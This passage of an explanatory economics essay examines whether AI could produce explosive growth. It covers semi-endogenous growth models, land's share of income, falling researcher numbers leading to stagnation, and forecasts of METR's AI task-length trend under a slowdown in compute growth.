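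The table compares the two cases, assuming a constant population, a β of 3 and ideas that initially grow by 1 percent a year. In the right-hand column, people save 20 percent of output, machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output.

| Years | Growth if output can buy only research (percent a year) | Growth if it can buy research and all other work (percent a year) |
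|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20 |

Growth in the right-hand column passes 30 percent after about 56 years. The delay is long because β is high, and faster progress at the start would shorten it.

Land complicates this because its supply is fixed. If output can buy every input except land, the feedback works only if γ exceeds land's share of income. Kremer's model, in which higher output supports a larger population, leads to the same rule. He used one third as a high estimate of land's share, based on what farmers paid their landlords in crops. If ideas had been as hard to find in the past as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the twentieth century, γ would have been about one third, and the feedback would barely have worked, if at all. Jones's 2001 model fitted the long record best with a β of 0.5, which leaves a wide margin.

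Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition, not because research became harder. In models of this kind, growth accelerates at both values of β when extra output can increase the population, and doesn't otherwise. This holds if land's share was well below a third. If the share was higher, harder research could have ended the acceleration without any change in fertility.

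### AI as labour that can be built

Davidson's case for explosive growth builds on this reasoning. He defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. An economy can use its output to build AI systems and robots, much as more output once led to more people. If these machines can do all the work that people do, the old feedback returns. More ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI workers, and those workers find more ideas. Machines may not need to replace people completely. If the elasticity of substitution (ε) between capital and labour as a whole rose above 1, accumulating machines could raise output without limit even if the population stayed the same.

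Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause such growth. The 30 percent figure now looks low. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all of an AI developer's coding by mid-2032, and a 60 percent chance that AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks would follow within three years. If sufficiently capable AI is nearly certain to arrive this century, then by Davidson's reasoning the chance of explosive growth is more than one third.

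The second number is harder to judge because it depends on how economies behave under conditions nobody has seen. Even China, while catching up, averaged only 9.5 percent growth a year between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900 was also unprecedented. Growth can therefore exceed its historical range, but those increases took centuries. Economists in a survey he cites were 90 percent confident that growth in GDP per capita would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI.

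William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth and found none. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040. One sign to watch is capital's share of income. In a model with ε at 1 and β at 3, that share would have to exceed 75 percent in both production and research before growth accelerated without limit. In American private business, it was 42 percent in 2023.

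The most serious objection is that some essential work will resist automation, which can hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else. Regulation, mining, transport and slow physical experiments could also limit growth. Davidson gives less than even odds that any such bottleneck would prevent growth of 30 percent, partly because the rewards for removing it would be huge and a single country could go ahead alone. He says he spent little time on this question, although the forecast depends heavily on it.

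Growth could not accelerate forever. Jones shows that if there is a best possible technology, a fully automated economy would reach it in finite time. After that, the economy would grow at a constant rate by adding machines, as in the AK model, though that rate could still be very high.

The link from money to research effort is starting to appear in AI research, where many researchers report that AI speeds up their work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the size of this effect unclear but predicts that it will grow as AI improves. In the comments, one of the model's authors estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1 at the time.

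That estimate covers only research on AI software. Laboratory science and the production of most goods are much further from automation, and American GDP per capita is still growing at about 2 percent a year. The limited evidence therefore mainly concerns the case in which output buys research, where acceleration requires a γ above 1. There is hardly any evidence on the case in which any positive γ is enough for growth to accelerate.

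A single technology can meet the stricter condition even if the economy as a whole does not. Computer chips, with a β of 0.2, would meet it easily if better chips could do the research that improves chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies a similar test to AI software. In its model, AI improves itself faster and faster without extra computing power if its skill at choosing experiments grows more quickly than progress gets harder. The chance of this was 38 percent under one forecaster's settings. How much this acceleration would raise GDP would still depend on the work that software can't do.

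### What if the number of researchers shrinks?

Growth can also fall below the slow rate that the semi-endogenous model predicts for a growing population. Jones notes that deaths already exceed births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η as the population shrinks, and nothing replaces them. Knowledge then approaches a ceiling:

highest level of A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ / (λ × η))^(1/β)

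where A₀ is today's stock of knowledge and g₀ its present growth rate. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last, so all the research that people will ever do adds up to a finite amount. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson about falling fertility. Living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's level, assuming ideas now grow by 1 percent a year and λ is 1.

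| Decline in researchers (percent a year) | Ceiling if β = 3 | Ceiling if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The last column uses the formula for β = 0, A₀ × e^(g₀/(λη)). Even the early research models, in which ideas never get harder to find, predict stagnation when the number of researchers keeps falling.

The middle row roughly matches current fertility in rich countries. At 1.7 children per woman, with 2.1 needed for a stable population and 30 years between generations, the population eventually shrinks by 0.7 percent a year. After a century, knowledge would be about 47 percent above today's level, compared with 170 percent if it kept growing at 1 percent a year. Living standards can rise forever if average fertility is slightly above 2.1, but not if it is slightly below.

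A rising share of people in research would postpone the ceiling, and fertility could recover. AI could remove the ceiling, but automating research alone would not be enough if γ is one third. People would still have to make the goods that pay for the research, and a shrinking workforce would make fewer of them. In the middle row, automating only research would raise the ceiling from 1.7 to just 2.0 times today's level. If machines could also make the goods, population size would no longer limit growth.

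### Will AI trends hold because the GDP trend did?

People debating AI forecasts sometimes cite the long, steady growth of US GDP per capita as a reason to extrapolate current trends. They argue that GDP per capita stayed on trend while almost everything behind it changed, so AI capabilities may also stay on trend even if investment slows. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the two trends in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), but he warns that AI's inputs have been growing exponentially and that a change in their growth would probably change the pace of progress.

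The AI trend is the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and METR reports the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if computing power, or compute, grew more slowly. In their model, task length depends on the compute that developers use for training, multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation for ideas, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. This gives

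growth of task length = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. If compute grows half as fast, so does task length. Using the spending projections of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033. A straight line gave 2029. At a success rate of 80 percent, the delay was seven years.

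They checked one part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. Task length rose with compute similarly in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Their most questionable assumption is that compute alone limits research on algorithms, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute.

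A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found that, until 2010, the density of computer chips tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked the industry's cumulative investment, so a forecaster in 1990 would have done better by extending a straight line than by modelling investment. Another commenter replied with a study of 62 technologies by Béla Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted falling costs slightly better than time did. The two predictors were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. The same problem affects AI, because a quantity that depends entirely on compute will follow a straight line for as long as compute does.

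The history of GDP supports the model with inputs more than it supports extending the trend with a ruler. Most of the inputs that changed, such as saving and hours of work, affect the level of GDP rather than its long-run growth rate. Research, the input that matters most for long-run growth, kept expanding, so the GDP trend does not show what happens when research effort stops growing. GDP also averages over thousands of products, so a stall in one hardly shows, whereas task length tracks a single technology. Barak notes that computers' chess ratings plateaued from about 1997 to 2007 but otherwise rose steadily.

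Recent progress has been faster than both forecasts. A review on the blog emptysqua.re of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a task length of 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. A doubling time of seven months would have given less than three hours, but the actual doubling time was about three months. *METR Time Horizons* found a doubling time of three to four months in the 2024 and 2025 data, and suggests that AI companies discovered new training methods that needed only a fraction of their compute. The author nevertheless guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

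A working month of 167 hours is less than four doublings away from 12 hours. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in the spring of 2028, so the forecast of 2033 looks much too late. But this does not show that compute is unimportant, because the slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' scenario would only be starting by then. Before that, their model and the straight line predict nearly the same thing.

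The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several curves that are similar over the past data but diverge widely in their forecasts, much as exponential and additive growth do for American productivity. The measure is also becoming less reliable, since METR's longest tasks take a person only about 16 hours. METR (2026) adds that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration.
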